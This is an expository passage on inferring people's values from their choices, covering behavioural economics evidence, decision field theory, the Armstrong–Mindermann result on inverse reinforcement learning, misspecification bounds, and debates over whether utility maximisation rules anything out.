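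In 2015 Henry Farber repeated the analysis with electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Most drivers worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they could have expected the increase, and very few cut their hours as sharply as a daily target implies. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to respond more. Farber also found that taxis are hard to get in the rain, but drivers' hourly earnings don't rise then, so the shortage isn't caused by drivers reaching their targets early.

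Farber's data are far better, so the standard prediction is now a good first guess about drivers' hours. But daily earnings may still have some effect. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that New York drivers were more likely to stop after earning more that day, and that money earned in the last few hours had the largest effect. A daily target that adjusts during the day could produce that pattern, but a fixed one wouldn't, because a dollar earned in the morning would count towards it as much as one earned in the afternoon.

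### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers have proposed several reasons why values fitted in one setting predict badly in another. Each implies that something different should change a person's choices:

| Explanation | What should change her choices |
|---|---|
| She considers choices one at a time (narrow bracketing) | Showing her several choices together |
| She acts out of habit | Removing the familiar setting or routine |
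| The context constructs or activates her values | Rewording the question or reminding her of a different role |
| Her tastes change | Letting time pass, with everything else the same |
| She has beliefs that the forecaster doesn't know about | Giving her better information about the odds |

Tversky and Kahneman tested narrow bracketing in the same 1981 paper as the disease problem. They asked people to choose between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining \$1,000, and also between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$1,000. Most people, 73 per cent, took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of gaining \$240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$760. The two rejected options give a 25 per cent chance of gaining \$250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$750, which is a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds.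 When Tversky and Kahneman showed other people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

Narrow bracketing could also explain why people refuse small favourable bets. Suppose someone turns down a bet with equal chances of losing \$100 and gaining \$200. If she accepted a hundred such bets, she would make \$5,000 on average and have less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money overall. Life offers many small risks with good odds, so someone who considered them together would usually take them.

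Alcoa employees' choices of health plan give some evidence of habit. When the company replaced its plans between 2003 and 2004, the correlation between an employee's old and new choices was only 0.20. Between 2004 and 2005, when the plans stayed the same, it was 0.85 to 0.9. Einav and colleagues attribute this to inertia. The 0.20 correlation is about as low as the average correlation between different areas of life, so a new set of options can make a forecast as inaccurate as a new area of life does.

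A habit can also persist after its reward has gone. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was stale or fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room they ate much less of the stale popcorn. A forecaster who inferred from the cinema that they liked stale popcorn would have overestimated how much of it they would eat in the meeting room.

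If people construct their values when asked, those values should depend on details that have nothing to do with the goods. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those with low numbers. Yet they consistently offered more for better products, such as a good bottle of wine rather than an ordinary one. A utility function could fit one student's offers very well and still fail to predict what she would offer after hearing a different number. Replications of this kind of experiment have often found smaller effects.

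Context might instead activate values that people already have. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked bank employees to toss coins in private and report the results, with a cash prize for each winning toss. Employees first asked about their jobs reported winning 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those asked about their leisure. In 2019 Zoe Rahwan and her colleagues found no significant effect in other groups of bankers, so we can't assume that reminding people of their work makes them less honest.

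Changing tastes can't explain much at Alcoa, because employees chose all five kinds of insurance in the same few weeks. They may have set up their pensions long before, and their tastes could have changed since. But recent hires had to make all six decisions within about two years, and their health and pension choices were even less correlated than other employees'. When Steffen Andersen and his colleagues questioned the same Danes twice over 17 months, some people's attitudes to risk changed, but the group became neither more nor less cautious overall.

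Unknown beliefs are harder to rule out. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, 2011) shows that households choose deductibles as though they had distorted the probability of a claim. In the version published in 2013, they acted as though a 5 per cent chance were about 11 per cent. The household that paid \$20 to cut its deductible by \$250 would then value the extra cover at \$27.50, and would buy it even with no aversion to risk. We can't tell from households' choice of deductible whether they overestimate the chance or know it and give it too much weight. If they overestimate it, telling them the true figure should change what they buy.

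At Alcoa, controlling for employees' predicted and actual claims barely reduced the correlations between their insurance choices, so differences in risk probably weren't the main reason those choices were correlated. But claims data don't measure what employees expected from the stock market. Someone who thinks shares are about to crash will put her pension into low-risk funds even if she takes risks in everything else. That could partly explain why pension choices were so weakly related to insurance choices.

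Several explanations may be right at once, so some researchers assume that a person's preferences are stable and use her choices to infer what those preferences could be. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) did this with households' deductibles on three kinds of insurance, using a model that includes expected utility and several alternatives to it. A forecaster who can vary the model enough may be able to fit all of a household's policies with one set of values. The hard test is whether the fitted model predicts the household's choice on a policy that was not used to fit it.

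### How long she thinks about it

A person's choice could depend on how she reached it, as well as on what she wanted and believed. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, argues that this makes utility functions a misleading way to think about human beings. Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that theories based on utility treat values as fixed, don't explain where those values come from, and don't account for hesitation or the time people take to decide.

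Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It starts from expected utility and adds one complication at a time. In his example, action A gains 200 units of utility in one state of the world and loses 200 in another. Action B loses 500 in the first state and gains 500 in the second. According to the theory, a person deciding between them shifts her attention back and forth between the two states. She leans towards A when she thinks about the first state and towards B when she thinks about the second. She chooses an action once her preference for it reaches a threshold, which is higher for important decisions.

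Suppose the first state has a 55 per cent chance, so A has the higher expected utility (20, compared with −50 for B), and her attention falls on each state as often as it is likely to happen. Each time she thinks about a state, she takes one step towards the action that is better in it. We can then work out how often she will choose A:

| Steps needed to decide | Starting neutral | Starting one step towards B |
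|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 47% |
| 10 | 88% | 85% |

If B is what she did last time, she may start out leaning towards it. She will then usually choose B in a hurry, but A if she takes her time. Her values and beliefs are the same in both cases. A forecaster who watched her make quick decisions would infer that she preferred B, and would mispredict the decisions she takes her time over. None of the five explanations above predicts that more time alone will change her choice in this way.

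According to the theory, people also pay more attention to consequences as they get closer to committing themselves, and their attention to bad consequences rises faster than their attention to good ones. This would explain why someone happily books a parachute jump in March and refuses to leave the plane in June. Without this effect, the forecaster would have to suppose that she stopped wanting to jump sometime between March and June.

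Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much this theory helps. One pointed out that a model is useful only if it predicts better than its rivals, and doubted that success in artificial laboratory tasks would justify such a complicated theory. Another thought the theory might not go far enough, because it still assumes that what people want stays fixed while their attention shifts. Sotala had made this second point in the essay. He also accepted that a utility function can be a useful simplification in some situations.

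One commenter also disputed the theory's use of chance, arguing that attention doesn't move at random and that we treat it as random because we don't know what drives it. If he is right, attention is another reason why predictions are poor in new settings. An insurance form that prints the cost of a house fire in large type will make people think about fires more often, so a forecaster can't use the attention he measured with one form to predict choices on another.

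Another commenter claimed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but a function built to fit whatever a person does can't predict a choice before the person makes it.

### What still carries over

Predictions about prices carry over well from one setting to another. In the discussion of Sotala's essay, the commenter who doubted decision field theory pointed out that simple economics predicts that people buy less of something when its price rises and that legal price caps cause shortages. Another replied that such predictions are trivial and don't show what any particular person will do.

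Both have a point, because these predictions can succeed even if people don't maximise utility. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that even people who choose at random tend to buy less of something when its price rises, because they can afford less. Suppose each customer has \$60 and spends a random share of it on coffee, half on average. At \$3 a cup they buy ten cups on average, and at \$4 they buy seven and a half. A forecaster could correctly predict this fall from their love of coffee without learning anything about how they choose.

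Predictions about prices are also less certain when a change has several effects. One commenter listed the minimum wage among the policies most economists oppose, but took it off the list after another cited a survey in which about half the respondents wanted to abolish it and half wanted to keep or raise it.

Broad tendencies also carry over, especially if the forecaster has seen many of a person's choices. The average correlation between two of the Alcoa insurance choices was about 0.26. If it were the same for five more similar choices, the correlation between an employee's average caution in the first five and in the second five would be about 0.64. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that an employee is generally cautious about insurance, without being sure which dental plan she will buy.

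Averaging over many people removes much of the uncertainty about individuals, but it doesn't remove differences in how much risk people take in different areas of life. At Alcoa, 52 per cent of employees chose the safest health plan and 70 per cent the safest dental plan, but only 17 per cent put all their pension contributions into low-risk funds. Nobody could have predicted the pension figure from the other two. But if the company had made the safest health plan more expensive, a forecaster could have predicted that fewer employees would choose it.

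## Can values be read off behaviour without knowing the machinery?

The households that paid \$20 to cut their insurance deductible may have disliked risk, or they may have treated a 5 per cent chance of a claim as though it were 11 per cent. We can't estimate how cautious they were without assuming something about how they turned chances into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough to work out both the values and the decision machinery without such assumptions, and argues that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

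Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from what it does. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, not only to final outcomes. For example, researchers inferred a reward function for roads from the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took. To do this, they had to assume that drivers usually choose routes with a higher total reward.

### Planners and reward functions

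Armstrong and Mindermann call the decision machinery a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every state. All the agent's skills, biases and blind spots belong to the planner. If the agent's actual policy is $\pi$, a planner and a reward function are compatible with its behaviour when

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function $R$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$, because we can pair it with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. We therefore can't infer anything about values from behaviour until we restrict the planner.

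Armstrong had illustrated the problem in an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, with a simple agent called H. There are two buttons, which we can call left and right, and a switch that only an outsider can press. H presses the left button until someone presses the switch, then presses the right button until someone presses the switch again, and so on. These three pairs all produce exactly this behaviour:

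| Planner | Rewards for left and right, switch off | Rewards for left and right, switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and follows H's policy | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. We can construct all three for any agent, including a person. If a woman leaves her keys at home, the fully rational pair implies that she wanted to leave them there. The anti-rational pair implies that she wanted to take them, but also that she wanted the opposite of everything else she has ever done. The indifferent pair implies that she wants nothing.

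H also has more natural interpretations. Perhaps it wants to press the left button and the switch overrides its wishes, as forced brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press the right button and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. We can't tell which interpretation is right, even though we know H's whole program.

Some readers of the essay thought that H was too simple to have values. One compared it to a retractable pen, which also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and asked what the pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values, like H's, change with considerations that may or may not be relevant. The pen comparison is a good reason not to ascribe values to H, but it doesn't solve the general problem, because the three degenerate pairs fit everything a person does even if we are sure she has values.

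### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 10,000 bits long.

1. We can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instructions for doing this take 50 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits. Otherwise we would have a program for the policy shorter than 10,000 bits.
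2. We can also build the fully rational pair from the policy. We give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and have the planner choose the highest reward. If these instructions take 100 bits, the pair takes at most 10,100 bits.
3. The fully rational pair is therefore within 150 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

The same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs. The extra instructions don't get longer when the person is more complicated, so for a real human they would be a tiny part of the total length.

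A sensible description of a person would include her aims, such as saving for old age, her biases, such as caring too much about the present, and the strength of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the description more complex than the degenerate pairs, but they don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible description. Part of their argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answers to Allais's choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

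If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simplicity could count heavily against the sensible description. The standard way to apply such a preference is to halve a description's initial probability for each extra bit, so a description 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also can't distinguish her values from their exact opposite. If we negate her reward function and have the planner negate its input, the policy stays the same, and the new pair of planner and reward function is barely longer than the old one. For example, the same behaviour could come from a woman who wants friends and is fairly good at making them, or from one who wants to be alone and is equally bad at avoiding people.

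Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If we limit only the complexity of the reward function, the indifferent pair does best, since its rewards are all zero. If we limit only the complexity of the planner, the fully rational and anti-rational pairs do best. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but we could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair for some situations and the fully rational pair for the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and the indifferent pair was still close to the simplest.

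The proof assumes that we know the agent's whole policy and how its environment responds to every action. That is already more than anyone knows about a person, so more data wouldn't remove the difficulty. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward function are short to write. Someone could design a language that describes the correct planner and reward function in a single character, but they would have to know both first.

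Other ambiguities in inferring values are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no choices, just as doubling every utility doesn't. If we know that an agent is fully rational, we can narrow down its reward function by watching it in many different environments. This may not work if the agent could be irrational, because we can explain anything it does in a new environment as either a preference or a mistake.

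### What this means for a forecaster

The theorem is only about how to divide a policy into values and machinery, so it is less of a problem for forecasters than it may seem. Someone who knew a person's whole policy could predict all her choices in the situations it covers without knowing what she wanted, because every pair of values and machinery that fits the policy would give the same predictions. A preference for simplicity can still help a forecaster guess the rest of a policy from the part they have seen.

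The division between beliefs and utilities matters when a forecaster changes one and keeps the other. When the colleague in the first section heard about a signal fault, we changed her beliefs about the 5.20 and kept her utilities. Different pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit the same observed behaviour can lead to different predictions about the effect of such a change.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagined a chess program that would rather lose with both bishops than win without them. Armstrong asked how we could tell it from a program that wants to win but overvalues bishops because it was badly programmed. Suppose both programs have always refused to give up a bishop. We then let them search further ahead in a position where giving up a bishop forces checkmate. The program that wants to win will now give it up, and the other won't. A forecaster who had mistaken one program for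 the other would have predicted every earlier move correctly but this one incorrectly.

We can do the same with H. Suppose an engineer gives it control of the switch before its first turn, and it uses that control rationally to get what it wants:

| What H wants | What it does with the switch |
|---|---|
| To press the left button | Disconnects it |
| To press the right button | Presses it once, then disconnects it |
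| To press whichever button the switch selects | Has no reason to do anything |

The opposite pair, which negates both the planner and the reward function, gives the same predictions as the original in any new setting, as long as the forecaster keeps the two parts together. Its predictions go wrong if she replaces the planner but keeps the negated reward function, for example by assuming that the person will get good advice and follow it. The forecaster would then predict that the woman who wants friends will use the advice to avoid people.

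A forecaster can test her choice of pair by letting the chess program search further. This improves her predictions, but it doesn't prove what the program's goal is, because we can always construct degenerate pairs that fit the new behaviour too. This makes helping an agent harder than predicting it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes it a bad choice. Measured by that function, the helper's result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

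### Assuming which acts are mistakes

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A forecaster who imagines herself in someone else's place makes such an assumption, since she uses her own mind as a model of how the other person turns aims into actions.

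The commenter who imagined the bishop-keeping chess program also proposed assuming that people learn to get what they want. In the example, a small child can eat either a cupcake or a cricket. The child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. On that assumption, the child wanted the cupcake, and eating the cricket was a mistake.

This assumption is sensible for a child trying new food, but it would give the wrong answer about some habits. If someone gambles a little more every month and regrets it, the assumption would lead us to conclude that he wanted to gamble all along. It also rules out the possibility that the child's tastes changed.

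We may be able to learn more by examining the machinery. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She decides to match his bet and see his cards. She may want to win money, and infer from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because it would flatter him, and infer from his confidence that he will. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same decision.

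If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she matched the bet when those chances were good or when they were bad. We would still have to know what each part of the program represents. With a human brain, working that out is much harder. We could also watch Alice play when she knows what cards Bob has, but to interpret her play we would again have to assume she was roughly rational.

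### Modelling particular biases

In a 2016 paper, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman instead listed specific biases that an agent might have, such as caring too much about immediate rewards, and inferred the agent's biases and preferences together.

For example, suppose a woman is walking to lunch. A meal at a café is worth 10 to her, and a doughnut is worth 5. She discounts hyperbolically, which here means dividing each meal's value by one plus the number of blocks left to walk to it. The café is six blocks away, and she passes a doughnut shop after four blocks on the way. Another branch is three blocks away in the opposite direction.

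| Option | Value when she sets out | Value outside the first doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 10/7 = 1.4 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/1 = 5.0 |
| Other branch | 5/4 = 1.3 | 5/8 = 0.6 |

A woman sets out for a café every day and buys a doughnut on the way. A forecaster who assumes softmax choice will infer that she likes doughnuts more than the café. A forecaster who allows for temptation will notice that she would have gone to the doughnut shop's nearer branch if she had wanted a doughnut from the start, and will infer that she prefers the café but gives in when she smells the doughnuts. If she has to order lunch an hour in advance, the first will predict a doughnut and the second a meal from the café.

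This kind of model can identify only the biases on its list. The woman may have a friend who works at the first doughnut shop, or she may be fully rational and prefer its doughnuts. Her walks fit these explanations too, so only the forecaster's assumptions rule them out. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but he should test them by checking whether she orders from the café.

### Learning the machinery from several tasks

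We could try to learn the biases from how a person behaves in several tasks, instead of listing them. Her goals may differ from task to task, but her planner should stay much the same. Rohin Shah and his colleagues tried this in 2019. In one version, they assumed that the planner was close to noisily rational and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. In another, they learned the planner from examples where they already knew the rewards. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah's team concluded that it is difficult to learn biases this way without prior knowledge.

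Watching a person pursue different goals in the same maze rules out some degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, but not all. If her behaviour changes with her goal, an indifferent planner that always returns one policy for that maze can't explain it. A fully rational planner still can, if we give it a new reward function for each task. The opposite of the correct pair also fits every task.

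Knowing what a person wanted in even a few tasks would help a lot in separating her values from her mistakes. If we know she was trying to reach the library quickly, we can't explain a long detour as something she wanted. In the pointing experiments, the researchers set the points themselves, so they could attribute bad aim to a false belief about accuracy rather than to an unusual preference for the red circle.

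### Inferring values from other values

People also care about many things they have never had a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that we can infer these values from other values we already know they hold. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin probably cares about, such as his health.

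In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference the agent expects it to make to other things she values. Take a woman called Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She dislikes injections, so getting the vaccine is worth −1 in itself. She believes that it will reduce her chance of flu from 20 to 5 per cent:

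$$V(\text{vaccine}) = -1 + \big[(-10 \times 0.05) - (-10 \times 0.20)\big] = 0.5$$

We therefore predict that she will get the vaccine. If she then hears that this year's vaccine reduces the chance only to 15 per cent, its value falls to −0.5, and we predict that she won't. A forecaster who had recorded only that being vaccinated is worth 0.5 to her would wrongly predict that she still will.

De Font-Reaulx blames the use of simple utility functions for the neglect of such links. Such a function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. This is a fair criticism of models that fit a separate number to every outcome. But expected utility theory can represent these links if we assign utilities to final outcomes. For example, we calculated the value of the 5.20 train from the colleague's beliefs about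 when it would get her home.

De Font-Reaulx's proposal helps a forecaster extend values she has already identified, but it doesn't help her decide which planner to assume. To infer from Miriam's vaccination that she dislikes flu, we have to assume that she chooses effective means to her ends. If we assumed instead that she was fully anti-rational, we would infer that she likes flu. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, and suggests reducing it by using prior information about a person's values and beliefs. For example, if Ben picks up a tin of anchovies and we know he hates them, we can infer that he probably thought it was tuna.

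The paper offers an argument rather than an experimental test. The scorpion example isn't very strong evidence that we reason from one value to another, because we could also predict the cousin's attitude just by knowing that most people dislike scorpions. The spider collector in Stich's example, though, might be delighted to find a scorpion. And if people's values were as closely connected as de Font-Reaulx suggests, we might expect their choices in different areas of life to be more strongly linked than the Alcoa study found for insurance and pensions.

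### How much a slightly wrong planner matters

Any model we assume of how a person's values lead to actions will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors still allow a forecaster to infer the right reward function. If she assumes the agent always acts optimally and it doesn't, she may not even find a reward function with the same optimal policy as the true one.

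Softmax is a safer assumption. Suppose a forecaster assumes softmax, but the agent follows some other rule that gives every action a chance and makes the best action the most likely. With enough data, she will still infer a reward function whose best policy is correct. She may rank the other policies wrongly, unless her only mistake was about how noisy the agent is. But the best action isn't always the one people are most likely to take. Chess players, for example, may be more likely to take a pawn than to make the best move if they don't see that taking it loses the queen.

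Both assumptions can fail if the forecaster is wrong about how much the agent discounts later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error in the discount can cause a large error in the inferred values. In 2022 they had presumed that the resulting error would be small.

We can put numbers on an example from that paper. Suppose a man can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Here are two reward functions he might have:

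| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight home | 6 | 6 |
| Going to the shop | 0 | 90 |
| Going home from the shop | 10 | −90 |
| Total for the shop route if later rewards count 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total for the shop route if later rewards count 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

A forecaster who believes that a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much can't tell these reward functions apart, because they give each route the same value. But if the right figure is 0.95, a man with the first reward function will stop at the shop and a man with the second will go straight home. However small the error in the discount, some reward functions are extreme enough to cause this problem.

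Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead us to infer the wrong values. Someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who slightly prefers coffee may both choose tea about half the time, so we could easily mistake one for the other. The mistake hardly affects our predictions while their choices remain this noisy, but it will matter if they start to choose more carefully.

These are worst-case results. The second reward function is unrealistic, since few people love going to a shop and hate coming back as much as it implies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a forecaster may do better if she can rule out such reward functions in advance, but she then has to be sure she hasn't ruled out the true one.

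Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also show that a tiny error in the assumed planner can produce a huge error in the inferred rewards, but their construction places the person's quirks at exactly the actions that the forecaster happens to observe. They then add an assumption that rules this out. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never makes her go back to vanilla. Given this assumption, and enough information to identify a single best-fitting reward function, they prove that

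$$\text{expected squared error in the rewards} \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities diverge from the assumed ones, and $c$ is larger when the choices are more informative about the rewards. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings of ten people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed nearly perfect play wrongly estimated where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in that model caused a large error in the inferred goal.

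This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. The experimenters also improved the planner by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour, which a forecaster can't do in a situation where she has never seen the players act.

Neither pair of results guarantees good predictions in a new setting. Skalse and Abate show that even a forecaster who assumes the right planner may infer a reward function that gives the wrong best policy when the effects of actions change. Hong and colleagues give no limit on how badly an inferred reward function can perform in a new environment, because some environments magnify small errors. For example, a forecaster might slightly overestimate how much a taxi driver dislikes left turns. She may predict his routes well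 in a city where one route is usually much faster than the others, but badly in a city where the fastest routes differ by only a few turns.

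## Does the theory rule anything out?

A taxi driver who takes sensible routes and one who circles the same block all day both maximise some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever each driver does and 0 to everything else, as we did for the fully rational pair in the last section, and this works for any behaviour. So if we know only that someone maximises expected utility, and not which utilities she has, we can't rule out anything she might do, a problem known as the triviality objection.

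In a draft of *Learning what to value*, a paper about designing artificial agents, Dewey (2011) gave a short proof. He wanted to find some pattern of behaviour that all utility maximisers share, and showed that there isn't one:

1. Take any agent, and write $A(h)$ for what it does after the history $h$, which is everything it has done and observed so far.
2. Define a utility function over complete histories. A history has a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one that $A$ would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.
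3. An agent that maximises this function has to do what $A$ does at every step, so it behaves exactly like the original agent.

Every agent therefore behaves like some utility maximiser.

### A function that comes too late

Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether Dewey's function is trivial. One took the proof to mean that human beings have utility functions, since we could in principle build a utility maximiser that does whatever a given person does. Another called it a Texas sharpshooter function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He objected that the maximiser has to run a copy of the original agent to find out which action has a utility of 1, and that labelling the action with a 1 changes nothing because the copy has already selected it. The first reader replied that anything that assigns utilities to its possible actions and picks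 the one with the highest utility is a utility maximiser, including this one.

Such a function exists, as the first reader says, but the second reader is right that a forecaster can't use it. Suppose we want to predict which of two trains the colleague from the first section will take on each of the next five working days. There are 32 possible sequences, and each has a trivial utility function that makes it the best, so knowing that she maximises one of these functions doesn't rule out any of them. We can work out which function it is only after she has made all five choices, which is too late to predict them.

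If her ordinary-day utilities and her beliefs about the trains from the first section hold all week, we predict that she will take the 5.20 every day. This prediction rules out 31 of the 32 sequences, so it could easily be wrong.

### Limits on what utility may depend on

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the theory is informative only if we restrict which utility functions an agent can have. In one of his examples, someone starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple.

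If her utility depends only on her food and her money, no utility function fits these trades. She must value a banana above an apple, a carrot above a banana, and an apple above a carrot, which would make an apple better than itself. But if her utility can also depend on the time, the contradiction disappears:

| Time | Utility of keeping what she has | Utility of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple: 0 | Banana: 1 |
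| 2 | Banana: 0 | Carrot: 1 |
| 3 | Carrot: 0 | Apple: 1 |

As long as a penny matters less to her than 1 unit, she maximises utility at every step. We can infer nothing from these numbers about what she will do at time 4.

Whether Allais's two choices contradict expected utility depends on the same kind of limit on what counts as an outcome. Choosing A and D contradicts the theory if the outcomes are just sums of money. But suppose that winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain 100 million. If we give that outcome a utility of −1, winning nothing otherwise 0, 100 million 0.9 and 500 million 1, then A has a higher expected utility than B (0.9 to 0.891) and D has a higher one than C (0.1 to 0.099), so both choices fit the theory.

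A limit can also be too strict. In a forum discussion, a commenter called Plinthist considered utility functions that depend only on what an agent currently observes. An agent that wanted paperclips could then care only about whether it can see a paperclip now, and couldn't connect its actions with their results. If we let the function depend on the agent's actions and its full history, Dewey's trivial function becomes possible again.

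We can't just ban utilities that depend on actions, because people care about what they do as well as what they get. Suppose a trader always makes the most profitable trade available, unless it is illegal, in which case he makes none. His utility function has to depend on his own conduct, but it still rules out all illegal trades and all less profitable legal ones.

### Stability and brevity

A forecaster also has to assume that the person's utility function stays the same. If someone chooses a banana over an apple on Monday and an apple over a banana on Tuesday, no fixed ranking of fruit fits both choices. But the assumption rules out this switch only if we also treat a banana on Tuesday as the same outcome as a banana on Monday. The forecaster may need to make some exceptions, for instance if the person ate four bananas on Monday night, and he also has to allow for noise. The more exceptions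 and noise he allows, the less the theory rules out.

A useful utility function should also be much shorter than a list of the choices it explains. Suppose we offer someone every pair from ten foods, which makes 45 choices. There are about 35 trillion ways to make them. A fixed ranking with no ties allows only 3.6 million of these, or about one in 9.7 million. It takes 45 bits to list her choices but only 22 to specify her ranking. With well-chosen questions, a forecaster can learn the whole ranking from 22 of her choices and predict the other 23. A trivial function needs a separate entry for every choice, so it can't predict any of them from the others.

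A utility function can be short and still predict no more than a plain description of the behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the example in 2018 of a robot that only twitches. We can describe it with a very short and stable utility function, which gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. This predicts the robot perfectly, but so does the sentence "it always twitches". A utility function is more useful when the same aim leads to different actions in different circumstances. If we know that a taxi driver wants to reach the station quickly, we can predict that he will turn left from one street, turn right from another, and take a detour when the bridge is closed.

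Bales adds that we have to restrict beliefs too. Suppose someone who cares only about money pays \$10 for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning \$1,000. She is maximising expected utility if she thinks the chance is above 1 per cent. We can rule out the purchase only by assuming that her beliefs roughly match her evidence.

All these limits require some knowledge of the agent. We assumed that the colleague cares about the meeting and getting home, and not about the colour of the train. We may not know which limits are reasonable for an agent that nobody has met yet, such as a future AI system.

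### The argument from money pumps

Some writers have tried to avoid this problem by arguing that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser. Steve Omohundro suggested such an argument in 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The argument starts from trades like those with the apple, the banana and the carrot. After three trades, she has an apple again and is three pennies poorer. If her preferences don't change, she will make the same trades again. After a hundred rounds, she will have lost £3 and gained nothing. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

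An agent that is good at getting what it wants shouldn't throw money away like this, so we should expect capable agents to have eliminated any such cycles. Violating some of the other axioms can also lead to a guaranteed loss. According to the coherence argument, if capable agents avoid all such losses, they will satisfy the axioms, and we can model them as maximising expected utility.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a more direct reason to expect some agents to have aims. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward, so the training has a built-in objective. The trained system may not have that objective, however.

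Shah objected that the coherence argument doesn't rule out any behaviour, because even the twitching robot is coherent according to some utility function. We can't tell that someone has wasted money until we know what she wants. A person who pays for a ride on a Ferris wheel gets off where she got on and has less money, but we don't call this a money pump, because she wanted the ride. Likewise, the woman with the apple might enjoy trading. To show that she has lost something, we have to assume that she cares only about food and money, but the argument was supposed to make that kind of limit unnecessary. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah in a 2019 essay, where he called coherent behaviour in the real world an incoherent concept.

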